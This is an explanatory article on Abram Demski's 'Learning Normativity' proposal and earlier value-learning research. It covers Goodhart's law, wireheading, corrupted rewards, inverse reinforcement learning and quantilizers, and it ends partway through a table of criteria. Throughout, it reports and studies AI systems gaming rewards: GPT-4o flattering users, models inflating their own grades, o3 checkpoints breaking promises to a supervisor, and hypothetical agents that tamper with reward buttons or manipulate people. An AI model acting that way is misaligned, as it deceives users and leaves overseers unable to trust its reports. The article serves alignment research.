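# Learning normativity: Abram Demski's proposal for value learning without trusted feedback

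## Background: the problem of handing values to a machine

*Learning Normativity* is a research proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Abram Demski published it in November 2020, when he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense of what one "should" do, and includes the question of how to decide what is correct. The proposal concerns AI systems that must learn this behaviour from people who cannot define it exactly and who make mistakes when teaching it.

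The problem of giving a machine values is older than Demski's proposal. Suppose a person trains an AI assistant to draft her letters by pressing a button whenever she likes a draft. A training program then adjusts the assistant to make drafts like the ones she approved more likely. Commercial chatbots get part of their training in much the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers train ChatGPT by giving the model a prompt, rating its responses according to several reward signals, and updating it to make higher-rated responses more likely.

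### Loss functions and value learning

A loss function is a rule that scores outputs, and developers build a learning system to minimise that score. For a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, the loss might be the number it labels wrongly. A value function or utility function also scores outputs, but a higher score is better. In the letter-writing case, the score is the number of presses.

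The person could try to replace the button with her own rule for a good letter, but she would soon find that she can't write one, because what matters varies from letter to letter. Politeness matters less in a complaint, for example, and brevity doesn't matter when the reader is grieving. Value learning is the attempt to avoid this problem by having a machine infer from evidence what people value. An assistant that drafts shorter letters because its owner has approved only short ones is doing a simple form of value learning. The button is its feedback channel, which is how she tells it how well it is doing.

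### Goodhart's law

The person wants good letters, but the training program counts presses, which are a proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy stops tracking its target when someone optimises it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". For instance, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with a team that plays worse than he expected from the general link between height and skill.

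The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that Demski wrote with his MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant. They distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which tend to appear one after another as optimisation grows stronger.

- Regressional: the proxy is the target plus noise, so the top scorers are partly the lucky ones. Suppose that the quality of a letter varies around 0 with a variance of 1, and that its score is the quality plus or minus 10 with even odds. A score of 11 then almost certainly means a letter of quality 1 and a lucky +10, since a letter of quality 21 practically never occurs. Anyone who knows these distributions can subtract the luck. The person with the button does not know them.
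- Causal: proxy and target go together without the proxy producing the target. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Extremal: strong optimisation leads to options unlike any on which the correlation held, where the proxy may fail abruptly and without earlier warning.
- Adversarial: some other agent manipulates the proxy on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant include agents that a sufficiently broad search could itself turn up.

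A mild optimiser may show no sign of the failures that a stronger one will meet, so good test results from the mild one are weak evidence about how the stronger one will behave. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same pattern in current systems, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but superficial correlates of quality later come to dominate the score.

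Sometimes the proxy was poor from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7. In the second half of training it averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03.

OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with something very close to a real reward button. In April 2025 it released an update to its model GPT-4o that added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks probably made the flattery worse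 because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it, but that test relied on much the same evidence as the faulty signal and so was unlikely to reveal the fault.

### Wireheading

Wireheading means seizing control of the reward signal directly, as an assistant would if it found a way to trigger the button itself instead of writing a flattering letter to get the person to press it. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food.

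*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof that an agent gets more reward by tampering than by working honestly if it can always tamper. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ below 1. Suppose also that tampering always gives a reward of 1, and honest work gives at most some r below 1. An agent that tampers at every step receives 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step, then gets the maximum reward at every later step, receives at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is above zero for any γ. The proof assumes that tampering is possible in every state, so it doesn't apply while a lock keeps the agent from the button.

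They also ran an experiment on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When Llama's own grades served as its reward for writing summaries, the reward settled near 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from outside, both ended near 0.20. When the models graded themselves but the grades didn't affect the reward, they still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades counted, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The models also didn't have to discover that they could influence their reward, because the experimenters had given them a way to do it.

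Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI designs, considered a literal reward button in *Reward button alignment* (2025). He expects that a few presses would be enough to make such a system want the button pressed, much as a few doses of a drug can create an addict. Its owner could then get useful work from it by promising presses, until it became able to take the button or manipulate her. One reader objected that human addicts often want to be rid of their craving, so the system's attachment to the button might not last. Byrnes replied that people have many competing drives, and that his set-up removes such drives beforehand. His forecast therefore depends on that design and may not hold for every system trained by reward.

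### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, divided the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing an objective, or loss function, that matches what the designers intend. Counting presses when one wants good letters is a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues the objective it was given. Hubinger and colleagues define the inner problem only for a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well by some internal standard.

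Their example of an inner failure is an agent in a maze that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. It becomes clear which goal the agent learned only in a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Nothing was wrong with the reward, and more training in mazes with red doors would not have helped.

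In the letter-writing case the two candidates are "write what she wants" and "write what gets a press". They coincide as long as she presses correctly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished between such candidates in real models. They took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. These taught one copy that its grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that the grader rewards honesty.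 For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%.

These checkpoints had received no safety training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all. Even so, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought its grader wanted, and ordinary scores would not have revealed that.

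### Embedded agency

The standard theory of rational choice does not easily account for an assistant that reaches for its own button. Demski and Garrabrant explain why with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it.

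Emmy is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the world it reasons about, so the world can change, copy or damage it. Most formal models describe Alexei instead. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In AIXI's mathematics, the reward arrives from outside through a fixed channel. But a real button has wires and is pressed by a real person, and the assistant can act on the button and the person as it can on anything else in its surroundings.

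### Robust delegation

Demski and Garrabrant split embedded agency into four connected problems: how an embedded agent makes decisions, how it models a world larger than itself, how it keeps its parts from working against each other, and how it hands over a task. In the last problem, which they call robust delegation, an initial agent relies on a more capable successor, which must still serve the initial agent's goal.

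Two things make this hard. The principal does not fully understand its own goal, so it cannot write that goal down exactly. It also delegates because it does not want to do all the thinking itself, so the successor will learn things the principal does not know and reason in ways the principal cannot follow. Checking each step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to royal succession, and to founding an organisation that keeps to its purpose after the founders are gone. They argue that malice is only part of the problem, since nobody can yet say precisely what it would mean for a successor not to be malicious.

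Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's own problem to helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, it may want things that make no sense on a better understanding of the world, and a helper who phrases questions cleverly can get it to ask for almost anything. An assistant far more capable than its owner would face similar problems, and good intentions would not be enough for it to know which of her answers to follow.

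Delegation from a human to an AI system matters most for alignment. The other form of delegation is from an agent to its own later self. Someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route and leaves the individual steps to her later self. She trusts her later self to pursue her goal, though she doesn't predict exactly how. An AI system that learns for years, or rewrites parts of itself, must trust its later self in the same way on a much larger scale. By 2018 researchers had formal models of such trust only for limited kinds of decision procedure, and Demski and Garrabrant saw plenty of room to extend them.

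People find making a successor very different from preserving their own goals, because they change themselves gradually and do not build altered copies. In a comment on *Robust Delegation* (2018), the blog version of this part of the survey, Garrabrant wrote that the difference is not fundamental. To an embedded agent, its future self is another part of the environment, so the two tasks are the same.

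The more decisions someone delegates, the more they need to trust the agent. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a principal who is willing to delegate any decision must totally trust the agent's beliefs if the two share values, and needs near-perfect alignment if they do not. Delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even under moderate misalignment. On this view, the owner of the letter-writing assistant is safe enough while it only writes letters. Demski and Garrabrant want an account that still holds when the successor is arbitrarily capable, which is much more demanding.

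### What the person has to trust

Suppose the assistant becomes very capable and its owner still has only her button. She has to trust that presses reach the training program when she makes them and at no other time. She also has to trust her own judgement, although she may be tired, misinformed or open to flattery, and a capable assistant could learn to bring about those conditions. Even if both are sound, the training program needs a rule that links presses to values. A press might mean that the letter serves her interests, that it pleased her for a moment, or that she wanted to get to lunch. Someone has to choose how the program interprets it, and OpenAI's engineers interpreted approving clicks too simply. She could let the assistant work out the rule from further evidence, but then she would have to trust whatever determines how it interprets that evidence.

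In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski proposed that no part of a value-learning system be completely trusted. The system would treat every kind of feedback as possibly wrong, and its designers would not expect a perfect loss function at any level. The system would learn how to act, how to judge actions, how to interpret the feedback that teaches it to judge, and so on through endless levels.

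## 2016 to 2018: why learning values left something else to trust

Before Demski proposed trusting no level completely, researchers had spent several years studying how a machine could learn what people value without assuming that its reward signal was correct. Most of the methods they proposed fixed a real fault, but each worked only if its designers could rely on something else, such as the person's rationality or the labels on the training examples.

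### Rewards that may be corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what an agent can learn when its reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot finds that water from the shower makes its reward sensor fail, so that it reads the maximum reward for as long as the robot stands there.

Everitt and colleagues model the problem with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and two rewards for each state, both between 0 and 1. The true reward is what the designers care about. The agent sees only the observed reward, which a corruption function produces from the true reward. This function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged where the sensor works properly. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent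 that knew the environment from the start.

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. If M and m are the most and least true reward that any agent could collect in the original world, then the most that any agent could collect in the mirror world is t − m. An agent that collects G in the original world collects t − G in the mirror world, so its regrets are M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. These add up to M − m, so at least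 one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem, because that difference is the regret of the worst possible agent.

The robot could decide that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but its observations fit equally well with a world where the cake reward is false and the shower really is good. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because unlimited corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They see it as a reason to state assumptions about the corruption exactly.

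They therefore assume that the designers have made some states safe from corruption, and that at most k of the other states are corrupt. These assumptions are still not enough for an agent that learns only from the reward in its current state. They construct cases with just two corrupt states in which such an agent loses 1 − 1/n of true reward per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that the designers have not made safe. If n is 100, the agent loses 0.99 out of a possible 1. This happens to an agent that maximises observed reward and, for almost any prior beliefs, to one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. The second agent fails even though it isn't trying to inflate its observed reward, because nothing it observes distinguishes a corrupt state from a good one.

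### Feedback from somewhere else

In these cases, the agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state, so it never gets a reading that contradicts a corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can learn about one state while in another.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If an ordinary agent observes 0 in A and 1 in B, it can rule out only true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, since both readings would then be wrong. That leaves three possibilities. An agent with decoupled feedback gets readings for both states from each state. If both states give 0 for A and 1 for B, the agent knows these readings are right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

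More generally, the agent can learn the whole true reward function if, for every state, it can get a reading from a safe state or from more than 2k states. With more than 2k readings, at most k are wrong, so the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues applied this condition to four kinds of feedback:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from the reward in its current state, meets the condition only if there is no corruption at all.
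- In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward from the actions of a person who knows it. These actions mostly give information about states a few steps away, so there may be too few readings. In one of their examples, the agent always misperceives the person's action in a certain state, concludes that she prefers that state, and stays there.
- Learning from stories can meet the condition, because a story can describe any state and the agent can hear it in many places.
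- Occasional careful evaluation by a person can also meet it, if the agent receives the evaluation back in the lab, where its designers have ruled out corruption.

Stories and careful evaluation escape the theorem, but only because the designers trust something else. With stories, they trust that the agent hears them accurately in most places, and with careful evaluation, they trust the lab. The positive result is also mainly about faulty sensors. If the storytellers share a prejudice, most of the stories will contain it, and a majority vote won't remove it. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

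### Behaviour fits many pairs of values and flaws

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the problem of inferring what people want when they act irrationally. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that people act optimally apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors. For example, someone may file her tax return late every year even though she doesn't want to pay the fine.

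To allow for such errors, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p, applied to R, produces exactly what she does. They assume the observer already knows how she would act in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help.

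Even then, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs whatever she does.

A common remedy in machine learning is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

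- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The absurd pairs add only a few lines of code to that. A sensible pair would also have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects her less for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible pairs are therefore more complex, but they don't prove this. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and that definition would probably solve the original problem.

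They do prove that simplicity cannot separate a pair from its reversal. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. In the letter-writing case, if one pair is that the owner likes short letters and presses the button for letters she likes, its reversal is that she likes long letters and presses the button for letters she dislikes.

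The reversed pair sounds silly there, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which both readings are plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. There are at least two explanations:

| | What Alice wants | How she estimates Bob's hand |
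|---|---|---|
| Money | To win the pot | From the odds, which make two tens unlikely |
| Love | To let Bob win, because she wants to seduce him | From his confidence, which suggests a very strong hand |

In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and Alice's play is rational under either, given her estimate. An observer who could read the procedure in her head might tell which is right, but would first need to know what its parts stand for. In practice, a friend of Alice's would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this works because the friend already makes many assumptions about how people think.

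Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest possible program. But that would amount to putting the answer in by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not remove the problem.

They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as rational, which it cannot get from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. But these judgements differ between cultures, and a person's judgement of her own values can change with the order of the questions. A designer therefore has to decide whose normative assumptions to build in, and then trust them.

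### What work of 2025 and 2026 adds

Later work has described these limits more precisely but hasn't removed them. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) surveyed how economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour. Both groups assume that people maximise expected reward, and both find that several reward functions can explain the same choices. The methods can still be useful. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%. A route planner can recommend roads that drivers like even if it is wrong about why they like them, but such mistakes matter more when an agent uses the values it has inferred to act in unfamiliar situations.

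Even if the person behaves exactly as the model assumes and the observer knows how the environment responds, her behaviour identifies her reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Roughly, adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it when she leaves, with an adjustment for discounting, will not change her behaviour. This ambiguity is a fairly mild problem, since all of these reward functions recommend the same behaviour in that environment.

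Having the wrong model of how she behaves is worse. The method still produces a definite reward function, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this need not be the agent's real one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question to the agent's whole model of the world, which observers also cannot fully identify from its behaviour. That makes it harder to predict how the agent will act when its circumstances change.

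*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which a rough approximation of the true reward would not be good enough, because any safe reward function would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about the true one.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept that behaviour alone is not enough, so they train a model on labelled examples that pair a person's behaviour with the reward function the person was really pursuing. The model learns to infer the reward function from the behaviour, without needing a theory of human irrationality. If someone reliably gestures at the object she wants, the model can learn what the gesture means even though gesturing is a poor way to pick the object up. With enough data and under standard assumptions, the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows. It also came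 close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of irrational behaviour.

The method depends on correct labels and on people behaving in deployment as they did in the training data. The second assumption is a strong one for an assistant whose actions may change how its owner behaves.

### Changing the feedback loop

Demski approached the same difficulty through wireheading. In three posts from 2017 and 2018 called "Stable Pointers to Value", he looked for a way to point a machine at what people want that would keep working as the machine became more capable. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, from February 2018, sorts the first post's designs into three kinds, each of which changes how feedback reaches the agent.

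- A reinforcement learning agent predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximise it, so it has an incentive to wirehead. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. Its designers have to trust the reward channel.
- An observation-utility agent scores plans with its current utility function and does not try to predict what that function will output later. An assistant of this kind gains nothing by jamming the button, because a jammed button does not make the letters better by its current standard. Its utility function can include uncertainty about what the person wants. But its designers have to trust their definition of how much she likes a plan, and an agent can usually manipulate that. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading.
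- An approval-directed agent picks each action by how much a person would approve of that action, without planning ahead to increase her total approval. This removes the reason to manipulate her later judgements. Its designers have to trust the agent's learned model of her approval. They also have to make it competitive with agents that do plan ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe how the hard problem can arise even when the agent is nearly certain of a person's values. Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 10 by her likely values. The agent could instead drug her so that she wants something very easy to provide. Drugging her is worth 5 by her likely values, but there is a 1% chance that whatever she wants after the drug counts as her true preference, in which case drugging her is worth 1,000. The expected value of drugging her is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95, which is more than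 10, so the agent drugs her.

Demski found a similar progression in the problem of giving a machine a goal in the outside world, such as building bridges. The simplest approach is to train a classifier on camera footage of people building bridges and of people doing other things, and have the machine pursue whatever the classifier accepts. The machine could then satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Its designers can add footage of such tricks as negative examples, but they would have to think of every trick in advance. This becomes harder if the rest of the machine keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

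In a better design, the machine first learns a model of the physical world, with no goal except to predict well. The classifier then judges situations in that model instead of the camera image. A machine that considers the video trick can now reject it for the right reason, which is that nobody has built a bridge. If the model changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

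But people have to label those examples, which creates a problem that more examples cannot fix. The machine might conclude that "building a bridge" means "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building for this system". This hypothesis fits the training data at least as well as the intended one, and better if the labellers made mistakes. A negative example could rule it out only if people labelled the same situation as both positive and negative.

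Demski next suggested having people give feedback on the hypotheses themselves. They might classify made-up examples of bridge-building in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything, which would separate the two hypotheses. He was not sure exactly how this would work. The machine would also have to explain its models in terms people can understand, so the designers would have to trust those explanations and people's ability to judge them.

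A change to the feedback loop can make a series of patches unnecessary, as when the world model deals with the video trick. In Demski's experience, new patches then became necessary at a higher level, on more important matters. In the comments on the post, he suspected that utility functions were the wrong thing to learn, and that a machine should learn what a person would want it to do in a given situation. But if the machine knows far more than the person does, it still has to explain the situation to them.

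### Quantilizers: optimising less

Another way to limit the damage from a faulty value function is to optimise it less strongly. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer for this purpose in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer needs a value function, a fraction q, and a safe distribution of options. The safe distribution might be the actions a person might take in the same position, weighted by their likelihood. The quantilizer ranks these options by value and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. It imitates the person when q is 1 and becomes a maximiser as q approaches 0.

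The safety guarantee follows from the definition. Let D(a) be the probability of an option a under the safe distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Options below the cutoff get a probability of 0. Those above it make up a share q of the safe distribution, and their probabilities must now add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q. An option exactly at the cutoff gets D(a)/q or less. So for every option:

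Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now suppose that some of the options are catastrophic and have a total probability of c under the safe distribution. Adding up the inequality over these options gives:

probability of catastrophe ≤ c/q

Suppose that one of a million equally likely letters would ruin the owner, so c = 0.000001. A maximiser that wrongly scores this letter highest will send it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 top-scoring letters, so even if the ruinous letter is among them, the chance of sending it is 1 in 10,000, which equals the bound of 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. The same argument works for any kind of cost. According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the safe distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

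Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves a higher expected value while keeping this guarantee for every possible cost. If no option may become more than 1/q times as likely, the best strategy is to make the top options exactly 1/q times as likely and drop the rest.

Everitt and colleagues found that a similar method helps with corrupt rewards. Their agent explores every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, it loses at most about 0.06 of true reward per step, whereas their other agents can lose nearly 1. This version of the result assumes that the agent can stay in any state and that high rewards are common.

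Practical results have been mixed. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) gave agents a misleading reward and human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In the walking task, the reward was for leaning forward instead of walking forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of the demonstrations only in the walking task and did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also showed that the quantilizer has the best guarantee only when the stated reward cannot understate an option's real value by more than a fixed amount.

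The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer makes many separate choices. With q = 1/8, a single choice can make an option up to 8 times as likely, but two independent choices can make a pair of options up to 64 times as likely. If the harm comes from the combination, the bound for one choice does little to limit the risk from the pair.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of c, so the designers have to trust the safe distribution. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, from 2022, points out that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. A natural alternative is to train a model to imitate human actions and sample from it, but then the designers have to trust the model.

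### Going meta

In July 2018 Demski discussed these problems with Lawrence Chan, who described a strategy of "going meta". If a machine cannot learn human values from behaviour because too many different values fit the same behaviour, perhaps it can learn how to learn them. People could look at examples of others trying to do things and label the values each person was expressing. This is close to what Schwarzer and colleagues later did. If the labelling failed too, people could teach the machine how to learn to learn values. Chan was mostly suspicious of this strategy.

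Demski agreed that each step up leaves a new problem, since the machine has to search for a good way of learning, and that search can exploit mistakes in whatever guides it. But he wondered what would happen if one took all the steps at once. In mathematics, a fixed point of an operation is something the operation leaves unchanged. The fixed point of going meta would be a system that already accepts human feedback at every level, so going meta again would add nothing. People would then have to trust only some extremely simple operations.

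His third "Stable Pointers" post, written the same day, sketches such a system and calls it recursive quantilization. It starts with an ordinary quantilizer whose designers don't know which distribution is safe, so the system has to learn one from human feedback. An unrestricted search through candidate distributions might find one that merely looks safe, so the system quantilizes this search as well. That requires a safe distribution over candidate distributions, which the system also has to learn, and the same problem recurs at each higher level.

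At the start, the system would be so unsure about what is safe that it would hardly optimise at all. It would fall back on a strategy its programmers had given it of asking people questions, favouring those that settle the most important uncertainties. To keep the number of levels manageable, it would apply what it learned at one level to the others. In effect, it would learn a single safe distribution for all of them, roughly corresponding to the human idea of doing things in a way that isn't "fishy". Demski did not turn the sketch into a mathematical model until late 2020.

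Demski introduced the idea as fairly hopeless, and his main worry was whether people could give the feedback it needed. At the bottom level they judge plans, which they can at least read. One level up, they have to judge whether a distribution contains only plans that the value function scores correctly. They would need to look at typical and unusual plans from it, check that this sample was representative, and inspect the code that generates the plans for signs that it was optimizing for some other goal. At the next level, they would have to judge distributions over these distributions and decide whether the system's method of learning could be relied on to evaluate all of them. Demski thought people could give useful feedback at these levels only after a massive advance in the ability to see what an AI system is doing.

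## November 2020: the criteria for learning when no feedback is trusted

In 2018 Demski sketched a mechanism before saying exactly what it should achieve. In *Learning Normativity* he first described the kind of learning he wanted and broke it down into nine criteria, then tried to build a model that met them. He offered the model partly because he feared the list would otherwise look impossible to satisfy.

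### Learning a language

Demski's main example is the way people learn to speak. There is, at least roughly, a right way and a wrong way to use English, and almost every child who grows up with it learns the right way. Demski calls this correct usage. Nobody can give the child a definition of it, but the child can draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Usage: most of what people say and write is correct, so common usage is a good guide. But people also make typos and write "could of" for "could have", and the child has to learn that these are mistakes.
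- Labels: a fluent speaker can usually tell whether a sentence is correct, but not always. Many readers reject "The horse raced past the barn fell" until someone explains that the horse that fell is the one that somebody raced past the barn.
- Stated rules: "add -ed to form the past tense" is helpful, but it fails for "went". Linguists have worked for many years on the full rules of grammar without finding them all, and children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them explicit rules.

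Demski summarizes this as "nothing is ever 100%". Each kind of evidence provides a lot of information about correct usage, but correct usage can differ from what people write, from what they accept and from every rule they have stated. He compares correct usage to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls inaccessible information, which an intelligent system may learn even though nobody can construct a fully reliable training signal for it.

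People are also better at recognising correct usage than at producing it. Someone who writes a bad sentence can often see the fault on rereading and fix it. Demski thinks a machine could use the same gap to improve on its teachers, by correcting its own output and learning from the corrections.

One reader asked how much of this is due to languages changing, and suggested that if French stood still, the Académie française, the official authority on the language, could probably write a fairly good set of rules for it. Demski replied that the problem would remain even if English froze today. Statistics about usage would still not match the rules exactly. People could state more of the rules, but never all of them, and they would make mistakes. In a 2021 review written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy objected that language has no single correct usage to learn.

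### A belief of 2020 about imitation

Demski also used the example to describe what it would mean for a machine to do better than its teachers. Such a machine would make no spelling or grammar mistakes, argue clearly and correctly, have broader general knowledge than a person, and write more exciting stories. In 2020 he expected that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, would never exceed human performance, because OpenAI trained it only to imitate human text.

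Since then, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, have trained a model only to imitate chess games and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in its data. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The chess result bears more directly on Demski's remark, because developers no longer train models like Claude by imitation alone.

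In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues showed one way imitation can produce this result. They trained a small language model on paragraphs from 100 simulated experts. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts about an invented world and held random false beliefs about the rest. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. The experts' errors were scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common one. When the model sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it did about as well as a single expert.

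This works only if the errors are largely independent. If most writers make the same mistake, the most common answer will be wrong, unless the people who know better also write more on the subject. So Demski was right that a common answer can be incorrect, though he misjudged how much imitation could achieve.

### Learning without a gold standard

In statistics, a gold standard is a proxy that researchers treat as the truth for a limited purpose, so they can measure other estimates against it. Demski wanted a theory of learning without a gold standard, and he used this requirement to distinguish his target from other approaches.

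Imitation learning takes what people do as its standard. Demski accepts that behaviour contains a lot of information about norms, but people don't always behave as they should. Approval-directed learning relies on what people approve of. Demski thinks this is the right way to read a verdict of "good" or "bad", because it treats the verdict as information about an action instead of a reward to collect. But the verdict can still be wrong. He treats rules the same way, as statements that very probably hold in typical cases.

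Demski also separates his target from value learning, because norms come from complex negotiation between people and so need not maximise any set of values. A family's custom about who writes the thank-you letters, for example, may be a compromise that nobody would have chosen alone. In practice this separation is less clear than the others, since Demski's criteria still refer to learning a utility function.

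Demski agrees that ordinary Bayesian learning can do without a gold standard, provided that the learner has the right prior (the probabilities it holds before seeing any data). Given data X and a question Y, a Bayesian learner works out the probability of Y given X without being told the true answer to Y. Its designers could try to learn the prior from people, and Demski thinks this would get them "99% of the way there". It would fall short because people do not fully endorse their own reactions. He leaves open whether 99% would be enough for safety, since he was trying to define the complete goal.

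### The nine criteria

Demski divides the lack of a gold standard into two problems: no feedback is perfect, and no loss function is perfect. He also calls for feedback on how a system reaches its answers. Each of these three demands comes with two further criteria that are not prerequisites for it. For example, a system could cope well with corrupt feedback without being able to accept uncertain feedback.

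| Group | Criterion | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No perfect feedback | Learn even though any one piece of data may be corrupt |
| | Uncertain feedback | Accept feedback that comes with any degree of confidence, including certainty |
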